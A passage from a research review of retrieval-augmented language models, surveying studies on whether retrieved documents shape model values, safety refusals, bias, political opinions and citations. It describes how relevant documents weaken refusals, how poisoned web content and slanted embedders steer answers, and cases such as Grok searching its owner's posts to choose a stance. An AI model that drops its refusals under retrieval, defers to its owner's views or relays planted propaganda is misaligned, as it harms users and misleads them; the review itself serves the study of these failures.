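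An earlier experiment found a much weaker effect. Trotta, Flek and Welch (2022), in *Nearest Neighbor Language Models for Stylistic Controllable Generation*, used kNN-LMs to control politeness, formality and toxicity. They gave the datastore most of the weight (λ = 0.8) and asked 11 students to compare pairs of outputs. The students judged output from a single-style datastore closer to the requested style 51.8% of the time, against 48.2% for a mixed datastore. They chose the kNN-LM over the model without a datastore only 49.3% of the time. With two to four people rating each pair, these figures are hard to distinguish from chance. The single-style datastores did better for politeness than for the other styles.

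One possible reason is that Trotta and colleagues had already fine-tuned their models on the text that went into the datastores, so the datastores had less to add. The formulas may also matter, because most words in a polite sentence also occur in rude ones. A kNN-LM adds weight to all of them, whereas Goodtriever's ratio largely cancels out the words its two datastores share. If so, how much a value changes with the stored text depends heavily on how the system uses that text.

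### Text and facts that an operator can remove

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) kept some text out of the model's parameters for legal reasons. They trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters mainly on public-domain text and permissively licensed code, and put riskier material, such as news, novels and private emails, in datastores that the system uses only when it runs. They compared the system with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on legally risky text.

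SILO alone had an average perplexity of 19.0 on eight kinds of text, most of them unlike anything in its training data, while Pythia's was 11.3. Adding a datastore with the kNN-LM method lowered SILO's perplexity to 12.0, closing about 90% of the gap. The RAG method lowered it only to 16.9. Both methods used the same model and source text, so the difference came from how they retrieved and used the text.

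To test removal, the researchers had SILO predict each Harry Potter book in turn. Average perplexity was 12.9 when the datastore included the other six books and 16.5 when it included none of them, close to the 17.4 of the model with no datastore.

SILO's parameters still mattered. When Min and colleagues replaced parts of SILO with the corresponding parts of Pythia, changing the encoder helped only slightly, but changing the model that predicts words directly helped a lot. They also warn that SILO may be more toxic towards marginalised groups and more racially biased because so much of its training text comes from old, out-of-copyright books, though they did not test this. If they are right, emptying the datastore would not remove the prejudices SILO learned from those books.

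SILO separates text by licence, while newer systems separate it by content. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, object that kNN-LMs look things up constantly without distinguishing between kinds of knowledge. Their model, LMLM, learns that people have mothers and birthplaces but looks up the fact that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio. The training program inserts such facts into the text as database lookup results and leaves them out when it calculates the model's errors, so the model has little pressure to memorize them. In biographies written by the 382-million-parameter version, a trusted source supported 31.9% of the factual claims, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and training text.

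*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from simple database entries to free-form text, which the model finds with an internal vector instead of a written query. Its 360-million-parameter version scored 21.2 on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, but only 0.7 with lookups turned off, close to the 0.3 of an ordinary model trained on the same text. This is strong evidence that the answers were in the datastore and not in the parameters. The separation was less complete for biographies, where factual accuracy fell from 34.2% to 18.7% without lookups but stayed above the ordinary model's 10.0%. Deleting entries removed targeted facts without harming the model's general abilities.

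Fine-tuning can also add lookups to an existing model, as in *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026). The aim is for the model to handle language while an editable knowledge base supplies the facts. But pretraining has already stored many facts in the model's parameters, and the model falls back on them when a lookup fails.

### Moving values out of the parameters

Developers could probably move some values out of the parameters in the same way. The handbook's deadline for reporting theft, like Napoleon's birthplace, is a specific answer to a specific question. A system prompt already keeps some rules outside the parameters, as text that a developer can edit. But a stored rule does not determine whether taking home a stapler counts as theft, or whether the answer should call the colleague "desperate" or "dishonest".

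The reasoning behind LMLM suggests that such judgements should stay in the parameters. Zhao and colleagues move specific knowledge out of the parameters because it applies in narrow contexts, and they keep what generalizes. A concern for fairness is useful largely because it applies to cases that nobody wrote down in advance.

This method would also be difficult to apply to values in practice. To keep a fact out of the parameters, developers must first mark it in the training text. For Co-LMLM, a large commercial model marked the facts in a small sample, and smaller models trained on that sample marked the rest. Developers could try to mark moral statements like "stealing is wrong" in the same way, but a novel can make theft look glamorous without containing any such statement, and the model would still train on the novel.

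Goodtriever is evidence that the tone of an output can depend on a datastore, but its base models had no training designed to keep toxicity out of their parameters. Feldman and colleagues did train their model to keep information out, but they tested it on facts, not values. To combine the two approaches, researchers could mark moral judgements in the training text, leave them out when calculating the model's errors, and then ask moral questions with a strict datastore, a lenient one and none. If the model's advice followed the datastore and showed no consistent leaning without one, the value would be in the datastore and not the parameters. If the model recommended mercy in all three conditions, it would have learned this from the remaining text. The second result seems more likely for broad values, because so much ordinary writing conveys them indirectly.

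## Systems that rewrite what they retrieve

RAG assistants and search summaries such as Google's AI Overviews rewrite the passages they retrieve. An operator who wants such a system to behave well might start by cleaning the datastore, since harmless documents seem unlikely to lead to a harmful answer. This applies step 5 of the corpus argument, that alignment is curation, to a datastore. If that step is right, a model that refuses harmful requests without retrieval should still refuse them when given harmless documents.

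### Safe documents and unsafe answers

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested this on eleven models. They collected 5,592 harmful questions, on subjects from malware to unlicensed legal advice, and asked each model every question with and without documents. When they supplied documents, a retriever picked five paragraphs from English Wikipedia by matching shared words, and they instructed the model to answer only from those paragraphs. They used an automatic classifier, Llama Guard 2, to identify unsafe answers.

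Some Wikipedia paragraphs could themselves help someone do harm, so the researchers had Llama Guard 2 and a second model check them. A set of five paragraphs counted as unsafe if both judges found a harmful answer to the question in at least one of them. By this measure, 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
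|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B were equally safe without documents. With safe documents, Llama's rate of unsafe responses rose to 7.9%, while Claude's stayed below 1%. Both models received the same documents, so the difference came from the models. Gemma-7B seems to have become slightly safer with safe documents, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in its documents. An and colleagues conclude that Gemma was simply bad at the task.

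For Llama-3-8B, unsafe documents were four times as dangerous as safe ones, yet 81.8% of its unsafe answers followed safe documents. The reason is that safe documents were so much more common. About 5,296 of the 5,592 questions came with a safe set and about 296 with an unsafe one, which gives these numbers of unsafe answers:

- after safe documents, 5,296 × 0.079 ≈ 418
- after unsafe documents, 296 × 0.315 ≈ 93

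The share that followed safe documents is therefore 418 / (418 + 93) = 81.8%.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of what curation could achieve. If an operator replaced every unsafe document with a safe one, and the 296 questions then led to unsafe answers at the same 7.9% rate as the others, the total number of unsafe answers would fall by 14%, from 511 to about 442. With no documents, it would be about 17.

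However, the questions with unsafe documents differed from the rest. Most were about malware, where Llama-3-8B was already weak without documents, so some of the 31.5% may be due to the questions rather than the documents. The label "unsafe" is also broad. It includes tailored legal advice, which An and colleagues accept might be appropriate from a system built on legal statutes.

The researchers read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents and noticed two patterns. In some answers, the model had used a document's information for a purpose the document's writers would have rejected. For example, one document explained why people deny climate change and how to counter them, and the model used its facts to write a misleading speech in favour of denial, as the user had requested. Other answers contained harmful details that were not in the documents, even though the instructions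 ruled out other sources.

### Documents with and without the answer

To find out what the documents contribute, it helps to keep the questions the same and change only the documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, did this with 346 harmful questions and five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They had Claude write each question from a particular Wikipedia article, so they knew which article contained the answer. The models received each question under four conditions:

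- no documents;
- documents that included the article with the answer;
- documents on the same topic without the answer;
- random harmless documents, such as an article about arboretums.

The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer to a harmful question, which here is a bad result.

| Model | No documents | With the answer | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
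| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also used three safety classifiers to judge whether the answers were harmful. The rates were lower than those in the table, partly because the classifiers classed some accurate answers about historical events as harmless, but documents containing the answer again led to the highest rates in every model. This supports An and colleagues' finding that unsafe documents are dangerous, and it rules out the questions as the only cause of the harmful answers.

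The results for on-topic documents give less support to the earlier study, in which An and colleagues found that nine of eleven models gave more unsafe answers with safe documents than with none. In RAG-Safety-Bench, on-topic documents left Gemma, Llama and Ministral about as harmful as they were without documents, or less so. Phi became slightly more harmful, though its rate stayed very low, and only Qwen became clearly more harmful. In one case, Qwen refused a request outright when it had no documents. With on-topic documents, it said they did not contain the requested information but then gave harmful advice.

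The two studies may disagree because they define a safe document differently. An and colleagues called a document unsafe only if both judges objected, so a passage containing part of a harmful answer could easily have counted as safe. The on-topic condition, by contrast, leaves out the article that contains the answer. Many RAG-Safety-Bench questions also concern details from a single article, and a model that never learned those details could not add them from its parameters.

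Random documents gave the safest results without making the models more careful. The models often declined because the answer was not in the documents. When asked about a way of causing fatal accidents, Phi called the request inappropriate if it had no documents, but with random ones it said only that they contained no information on the subject. Both replies count equally as refusals, although only the first expresses any objection to the act. If someone later added the missing information to the datastore, a system that had refused only for lack of it might start to answer.

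An and colleagues also concluded that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. That holds for Phi and Llama, which were the two safest models both with no documents and with documents that contained the answer. It does not hold for Qwen, which was third safest with no documents but the least safe with on-topic documents or documents that contained the answer. An operator who relied on tests without retrieval could therefore choose a model that is less safe than the alternatives when retrieval is used.

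### Pages that oppose the harmful act

If a retrieved document's values carried over into the answer, a page that warns against an act should make a model less willing to help with it. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested this with 1,405 real web pages on 320 kinds of harmful behaviour. A language model rated each page's stance from 1 (opposes the behaviour) to 5 (directly enables it). A second language model rated the answers of eight open models for harm, from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

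They also varied how the page reached the model. In the agent condition, the model received the harmful request with a web address and fetched the page itself. In another, the researchers pasted the page into the prompt. In a third, the model fetched the page in response to a neutral request and then received the harmful request.

| Page and delivery | Mean harm score (1–5) |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
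| Unrelated page, agent | 1.72 |
| Page opposing the act, agent | 2.25 |
| Neutral page, agent | 2.71 |
| Page enabling the act, agent | 2.91 |
| All related pages, agent | 2.66 |
| All related pages, pasted in | 2.47 |
| All related pages, fetched before the harmful request | 2.44 |

Pages that opposed the act raised the mean score from 1.80 to 2.25, an increase of 0.45 out of a possible 4 points. Nawal and colleagues describe this as a 25% increase, but percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1. Seven of the eight models scored higher with opposing pages than with no page, and the increase was statistically reliable in five.

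The harmful details in these answers were often missing from the page. When the researchers masked the words specific to the topic, the models went back to refusing, even though the page still opposed the act. So the page made the answer more harmful, but its values did not carry over into the answer. Its stance still had some influence, since enabling pages did more harm than opposing ones. (Pages with different stances also come from different sites and vary in length, so stance may not explain the whole gap.)

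These results come close to the swap test. Replacing opposing pages with enabling ones raised the average score by 0.66 when the model and delivery were fixed. Across models given the same pages and delivery, the average ranged from 1.67 for Phi-4-mini to 3.45 for Qwen2.5-7B, a gap of 1.78. Some of that gap existed before retrieval, since Phi-4-mini scored 1.17 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.97 with no page. Even so, an operator with these pages and models could have reduced harm more by changing the model than by keeping only pages that oppose the act.

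Filtering the pages in advance with Llama Guard 3 would also have missed most of those that enabled the act. Given only the page, it flagged 39% of them, along with 19% of the pages that opposed the act. A page on how a fraud works may be useful to a bank's staff and to a fraudster, and a filter given only the page has no information about which of them is asking.

### Why documents weaken refusal

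Researchers have offered three main explanations. The document may supply the harmful content, it may prompt the model to recall such content from its parameters, or the task of summarizing may displace the refusals the model learned in training.

The best evidence that documents supply content comes from RAG-Safety-Bench. Llama-3.1-8B answered 4.3% of the harmful questions correctly with on-topic documents and 41.3% when one of the documents contained the answer. But the documents cannot account for harmful details they did not contain.

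Recall from the parameters fits those cases better, and it also fits the finding that unrelated pages left the models no more harmful than no page did. An and colleagues tested how strictly models keep to their documents by asking harmless questions with random paragraphs supplied. Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% correctly, so it must have used its own knowledge despite the instructions. GPT-4o did so for only 2.9%. This difference could help explain why on-topic documents affect models so differently. Such documents seem to have suppressed Gemma's recall in RAG-Safety-Bench, since its correct answers fell from 25.7% to 8.7%.

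In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini and four small open models access to Wikipedia or the web. On one test of social bias, Llama-3.2-3B refused 80% of problematic requests without retrieval and 50% with Wikipedia. A single document produced most of the change, and adding documents or making the search much more accurate made little further difference. They favour an explanation based on the task, suggesting that retrieved text may shift the model from judging whether a request is safe to synthesizing information. An and colleagues make the similar point that safety training mostly uses requests without documents.

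The order of events also matters, which again suggests that the task has an effect. Nawal and colleagues' models were less harmful when they had fetched the same page before they saw the harmful request. The researchers attribute this to a model being less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to act on it. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5, working as agents, refused none of a set of harmful tasks until the researchers added a safety-reasoning step and made refusal one of the available actions. Both models then refused over 90% of the tasks. According to *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), refusals learned in chat do not carry over reliably to tool use, and the cause differs between models.

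Yet the task alone cannot be the whole explanation. A model that fetched an unrelated page also had to answer from a document, but its answers were no more harmful than with no page. Yu and colleagues claim that the loss of safety is largely independent of what the retrieved text contains, but their agents searched for text relevant to each request, so they could not have observed the effect of irrelevant text. The most plausible account combines the explanations. A relevant document makes a request look like an ordinary research task, and the model then uses whatever information it has, from the document or from its parameters.

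If so, a safety reminder should help, and it sometimes does. When Yu and colleagues told the Llama agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards, its refusal rate on the bias test rose from 50% to 78%, almost the original rate. But for GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia, the same instructions lowered the refusal rate on one test of harmful requests from 85% to 76%.

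### Fairness and political opinions

Refusal is a convenient value to measure because refusals are easy to count. Fairness is harder to measure because the fair response is sometimes to admit ignorance. Suppose money goes missing while a rich colleague and a poor one are in the office, and someone asks who took it. Without more evidence, the fair answer is that nobody can tell.

In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) used questions of this kind, along with other tests, on two Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They built datastores in which the share of unfair passages ranged from 0% to 100%. Answers became less fair as that share rose, and 20% was enough to produce biased answers. So far, the results are what the corpus argument predicts.

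An operator who removes only racist passages from the datastore cannot count on fair answers about race. GPT-4o became less fair on questions about race when the datastore contained biased passages about nationality or sexual orientation, even though all the passages about race were fair. Bias about physical appearance sometimes decreased when the datastore contained biased passages on other subjects.

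Even with a fully filtered datastore, the two GPT models were less fair on questions about age, gender and socioeconomic status than with no documents. Hu and colleagues found that the models gave more definite answers and fewer replies such as "I do not know". They think the retrieved text made the models more confident. The form of the fair passages may have contributed. Each contained a question, enough evidence to answer it, and the correct answer. A model that followed this pattern would give a definite answer even when it had no evidence, so passages with no bias could have led to biased answers.

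Processing retrieved passages before they reach the generator can also affect the output. In a test by Hu and colleagues with only unfair passages, reordering the passages by relevance made little difference to the output's toxicity. Having another model summarize them first reduced toxicity more than any other change tested. The operator can therefore change the tone of the answers without replacing any passages.

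Reading long texts can change a model's stated opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models 51 political questions, on subjects such as gun control and single-use plastics, before and after the models read up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of the questions, Claude 4 Sonnet on 18.4%, GPT-5 on 13.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 13.0%. Some of these changes may be due to chance.

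The models changed less when they searched for material themselves. GPT-5 changed its stated position on only 1.7% of the questions, and the other three on about 10%. But Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing an option implied a political position. GPT-5's choices changed in 9.9% of these cases after its own research, so checking only its stated opinions would have missed most of the change.

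Argument had a larger effect on GPT-5 than reading did. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, compared with 24.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The debates and the reading covered different subjects, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, GPT-5 shifted more than Claude in debate and less after reading, which suggests that no single number describes how easily text changes a model's opinions.

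"Belief" in these experiments means an answer or a choice of action, so the results describe what the models are disposed to say or do, not what they endorse. The answers also still depended largely on the model itself. After reading, each model gave the same answer as before to more than 70% of the questions, even though Geng and colleagues had chosen texts with strong political views.

### Retrieving examples of good conduct

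If retrieved text can weaken a model's refusals, the right text might strengthen them. Halloran (2026), in *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tests a method called RAG-Pref, which *MCP Safety Training* (2025) first described. RAG-Pref puts pairs of answers like those used in preference training in a datastore and leaves the model's parameters alone. It works as follows:

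1. The operator stores the preferred responses in one collection and the dispreferred ones in another.
2. When a request arrives, a retriever finds the closest few examples in each collection.
3. The system adds both groups to the prompt, with an instruction to follow the preferred examples and avoid the others.
4. The model answers as usual.

Halloran tested it on agents that can read and change files on a computer. The requests were for cyberattacks, phrased in friendly language without the alarming words that usually trigger a refusal. The preferred response to these attacks was always a refusal. The table shows the share of 115 test attacks that each model refused. "Fine-tuned" refers to models after SafeDPO, a form of preference training that used the same examples.

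| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with RAG-Pref | Fine-tuned with RAG-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32% | 47% | 63% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 45% | 95% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15% | 40% | 28% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% | 13% | 59% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16% | 19% | 64% | 64% |

In four of the five models, retrieving the examples worked much better than training on them. It was also much faster to set up. For the largest model, preparing the datastore took about six seconds, while another form of preference training took over 13 hours. Ordinary RAG, which doesn't contrast good and bad examples, lowered refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and in the DeepSeek model based on Llama.

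The operator improved the system's conduct by choosing text, which makes these the most encouraging RAG results so far for someone who thinks alignment is curation. But how well the datastore worked depended on what was already in the model's parameters. The same text raised refusals by 60 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by only 13 in Llama-3.2-1B. After fine-tuning, the smaller model's gain was 48 points.

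The instruction matters too. Half of the retrieved examples show the model doing what an attacker wants, and the system uses them to improve its output, as Goodtriever does with toxic comments. A different instruction could presumably make the output worse.

Halloran also gives a mathematical argument for including bad examples. Let X be the request, Y the answer, and Z⁺ and Z⁻ the retrieved good and bad examples. Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It obeys the rule

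I(Y; Z⁺, Z⁻ | X) = I(Y; Z⁺ | X) + I(Y; Z⁻ | X, Z⁺)

The last term is what the bad examples add. It is never negative, and Halloran proves that it is positive as long as the model's answers depend on the bad examples at all. But it would be positive even if the model imitated the bad examples, so the evidence that RAG-Pref improves conduct comes from the refusal rates, not the theorem.

Halloran measured helpfulness with general chat questions and a different datastore, so that test does not show whether the attack examples would also make an agent refuse ordinary requests to read a file. Attackers who know what is in the datastore might also be able to word their requests to get around it, a possibility Halloran leaves to future work.

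Examples chosen with good intentions can also lead to unsafe behaviour. Some agents keep records of tasks they have completed and retrieve them as guidance for new ones. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes cases in which harmless records turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The records were mostly about completing tasks, and the agents followed that pattern when they should have stopped.

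### Newer models

Halloran's models have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and none is among the leading models of 2026. Nor are any of the models in the other retrieval experiments, although some were leading models in their day. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

Some signs suggest that stronger models are less affected. In An and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed below 1% with safe documents. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, opposing pages raised the harm scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1 points, although Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose by 0.61. Text in the prompt can still improve a recent model's behaviour. Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, but this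 was not a test of retrieval.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) is the closest test on a model from late 2026. Lee and colleagues put 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, alone and inside five software packages for scientific work, which add instructions, tools and repeated calls to the model. They counted a request as successful if at least one of three attempts produced a harmful answer. One package raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 2% to 72%. No package raised the rate for direct requests to GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four, but attacks that kept rewording a refused request still worked more often with the packages than without. Lee and colleagues do not know which parts of the software caused the changes, so it remains unclear how much retrieval alone affects the newest models.

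## How sources are chosen, and what citations show

In many RAG experiments, the researchers choose what kind of documents the generator receives. In ordinary use, the retriever selects the documents and leaves out nearly everything in the datastore. The two imaginary librarians gave opposite advice because they chose different sources from the same shelves, and real retrievers can slant answers in the same way.

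### Ten passages and two scoring rules

A retriever's cut-off is the number of top-scoring passages it sends to the generator. One simple score counts shared words. Another compares vectors from an embedder, a model that gives texts with similar meanings vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual score is then the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector d:

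cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

To get q · d, the program multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. It then divides by the lengths of the vectors. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but suppose they had two, one for how much a text reads like a rule and one for how much it reads like personal advice. The question "Should I report a colleague who steals?" might get (0.6, 0.8), a handbook rule (0.96, 0.28) and a columnist's tip (0.28, 0.96). These vectors all have length 1, so the rule scores 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.80. The tip scores higher, at 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.94, because the question also reads more like personal advice than like a rule.

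The table applies both scores to ten invented passages. The shared words are "report", "colleague" and "steals".

| | Passage | Advice | Shared words | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report any colleague who steals to a manager. | Report | 3 | 0.80 |
| 2 | If a colleague steals, report it the same day. | Report | 3 | 0.82 |
| 3 | Anyone who fails to report a colleague who steals may lose their job. | Report | 3 | 0.77 |
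| 4 | Report theft to security, not to the police. | Report | 1 | 0.66 |
| 5 | A colleague stole from the till. I told our boss and I'm glad. | Report | 1 | 0.88 |
| 6 | I caught a workmate taking cash. I spoke to her and she paid it back. | Talk first | 0 | 0.90 |
| 7 | Before you get someone at work into trouble, ask them why they did it. | Talk first | 0 | 0.91 |
| 8 | Torn about turning in a friend at the office? Talk to them first. | Talk first | 0 | 0.94 |
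| 9 | A colleague who takes food home may be hungry. | Talk first | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | Most people who pilfer stop after a quiet word. | Talk first | 0 | 0.87 |

With a cut-off of three, the word count selects passages 1, 2 and 3, which all favour reporting, and the cosine selects 8, 7 and 6, which all favour talking first. Neither rule measures strictness. Their selections differ because the strict writers in this set happen to use the question's words, while most of the lenient ones share its tone. Raising the cut-off to six adds only one passage with the opposite view under either rule.

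### A small embedder and a large model

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured how an embedder's bias combines with a generator's. They used 145 questions that either a man's or a woman's name could answer correctly, such as a request for a famous athlete, and 200 political questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer. Their gender bias score is the share of texts about women minus the share about men, so it runs from −1 (all men) to +1 (all women). The political score runs from −1 (fully liberal) to +1 (fully conservative).

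The retriever always supplied one passage. The original embedder had a bias of −0.25 for gender and −0.43 for politics, scored on the passages it retrieved. The last column of the table gives the embedder bias at which the whole system's answers would balance.

| Generator | Topic | Generator alone | With original embedder | Embedder bias needed for balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Gender | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.38 |
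| Llama 405B | Gender | −0.57 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 27B | Gender | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.38 |
| Llama 8B | Politics | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 405B | Politics | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 27B | Politics | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

To find those last values, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned embedders to lean by different amounts, then attached 20 of them per topic to each of six generators. The results fitted a straight line:

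R = s·E + L + ε

R is the bias of the whole system, E is the bias of the retrieved passages, and L is the bias of the generator alone. The sensitivity, s, is how strongly the generator follows the passages, and ε covers other influences, such as irrelevant passages. If E is zero, the generator's own bias remains, so in most cases the embedder had to be biased in the opposite direction to make the system neutral. For Llama 405B to name men and women equally often, about two thirds of the retrieved passages had to be about women.

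Sensitivity varied with the subject. For Llama 8B, the figures in the table imply an s of about 1.0 for gender and 0.6 for politics, even though only the political prompt told the model to answer from the passage. Qwen 2 7B, a model outside the main six, had such a strong political bias and such low sensitivity that no embedder could balance it.

The embedder, with 109 million parameters, had more effect on gender bias than a generator nearly 4,000 times its size. Fine-tuning an embedder took less than two hours on a single chip and barely affected how well it found relevant passages. Kim and colleagues wanted to reduce bias, but an operator could presumably use the same method to increase it without changing the corpus or the generator.

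The corpus still mattered. When the researchers changed the mix of a small corpus, the bias of Llama 405B's answers changed linearly with it under both the original embedder and the balancing one. The relationship was no longer linear with a heavily slanted embedder. A likely reason is that an embedder that always prefers passages about women will keep finding one until few are left. The political scores for passages are rough, because they come from a language model that agreed with human judges 60% of the time, though the humans agreed with each other only 64% of the time.

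### Grok and Elon Musk's posts

An agent can also settle on a way of selecting sources while it runs. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released a model called Grok 4. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer to whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok's log showed a search of the social network X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)", and Grok answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches in response to questions about abortion and immigration, but none when someone asked for the best type of mango.

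Grok's system prompt told the model to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy and did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that Grok looked up Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own because it had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. The wording of the question mattered a lot. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. In another user's test of the original question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

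xAI's explanation, on 15 July, was close to Willison's. The company said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. In a follow-up post, Willison (2025) records another new instruction, which told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Searches for its surname had turned up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder, xAI had already said that it was working on a fix to the model itself.

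If Grok's opinion about the conflict came from the search at all, it came from Musk's posts. Those posts were a tiny part of what Grok could have read, and they influenced the answer because Grok had a habit of looking them up. The habit was a disposition to defer to Grok's owner, and it could have produced the opposite answer if Musk had changed his mind. The original instructions conflicted with that habit but failed to prevent it. None of these reports includes a rerun with Musk's posts blocked, so Grok might have answered "Israel" anyway.

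### Websites built for chatbots to find

Once people know roughly how retrievers choose sources, they can write pages to suit them. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites in early 2025, republishes other people's material, including Russian state media, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024 and argued that it was aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. Their audit for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, rebutted them 48% of the time and otherwise gave no real answer, according to infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation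 floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this. Its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions in April 2025. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, all 34 answers with Pravda links responded to very specific questions. They attribute this to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so searches return whatever else is available.

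The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on such claims, including Russia's supposed capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. But Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in only 20%. Mistral's eight answers about Volnoye ranged from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

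The gap between 5% and 70% probably has more to do with the questions than with the chatbots. The wording of a question also affects which sources a chatbot cites. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, examined 300 answers about the war in Ukraine and found links to Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the set went to the Pravda network.

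In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), six chatbots rebutted false claims from Russia, China and Iran about three quarters of the time, and failed less often than ordinary search results. The AI summaries shown above search results failed more often than the results themselves. Google objected that the questions were unrepresentative and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

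It is harder to establish that a page was designed to influence chatbots than that it does influence them. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos tested claims from another Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, and was concerned that such groups could adopt commercial techniques for influencing chatbots. flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots went along with leading questions about one time in six, but denies that this shows Russia designed the pages for AI. A page can mislead a chatbot even if its author never intended it to, though the author's aim may matter when assigning responsibility for the result. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) notes that an operator can at least block such a page at search time.

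### Support and cause

A citation under a sentence could mean that the cited passage supports the sentence, which gives a reader who trusts the passage reason to believe it. It could also mean that the passage caused the sentence, and that the system would have written something else without it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls the first property correctness and the second faithfulness. In its example, a model can name the capital of Germany without help, and cites a document because the document agrees. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the answer did not come from the document.

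A passage can also cause an answer without supporting it. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, some pages opposed a harmful act but made models more likely to help with it. Citing such a page in support of the harmful answer would be absurd.

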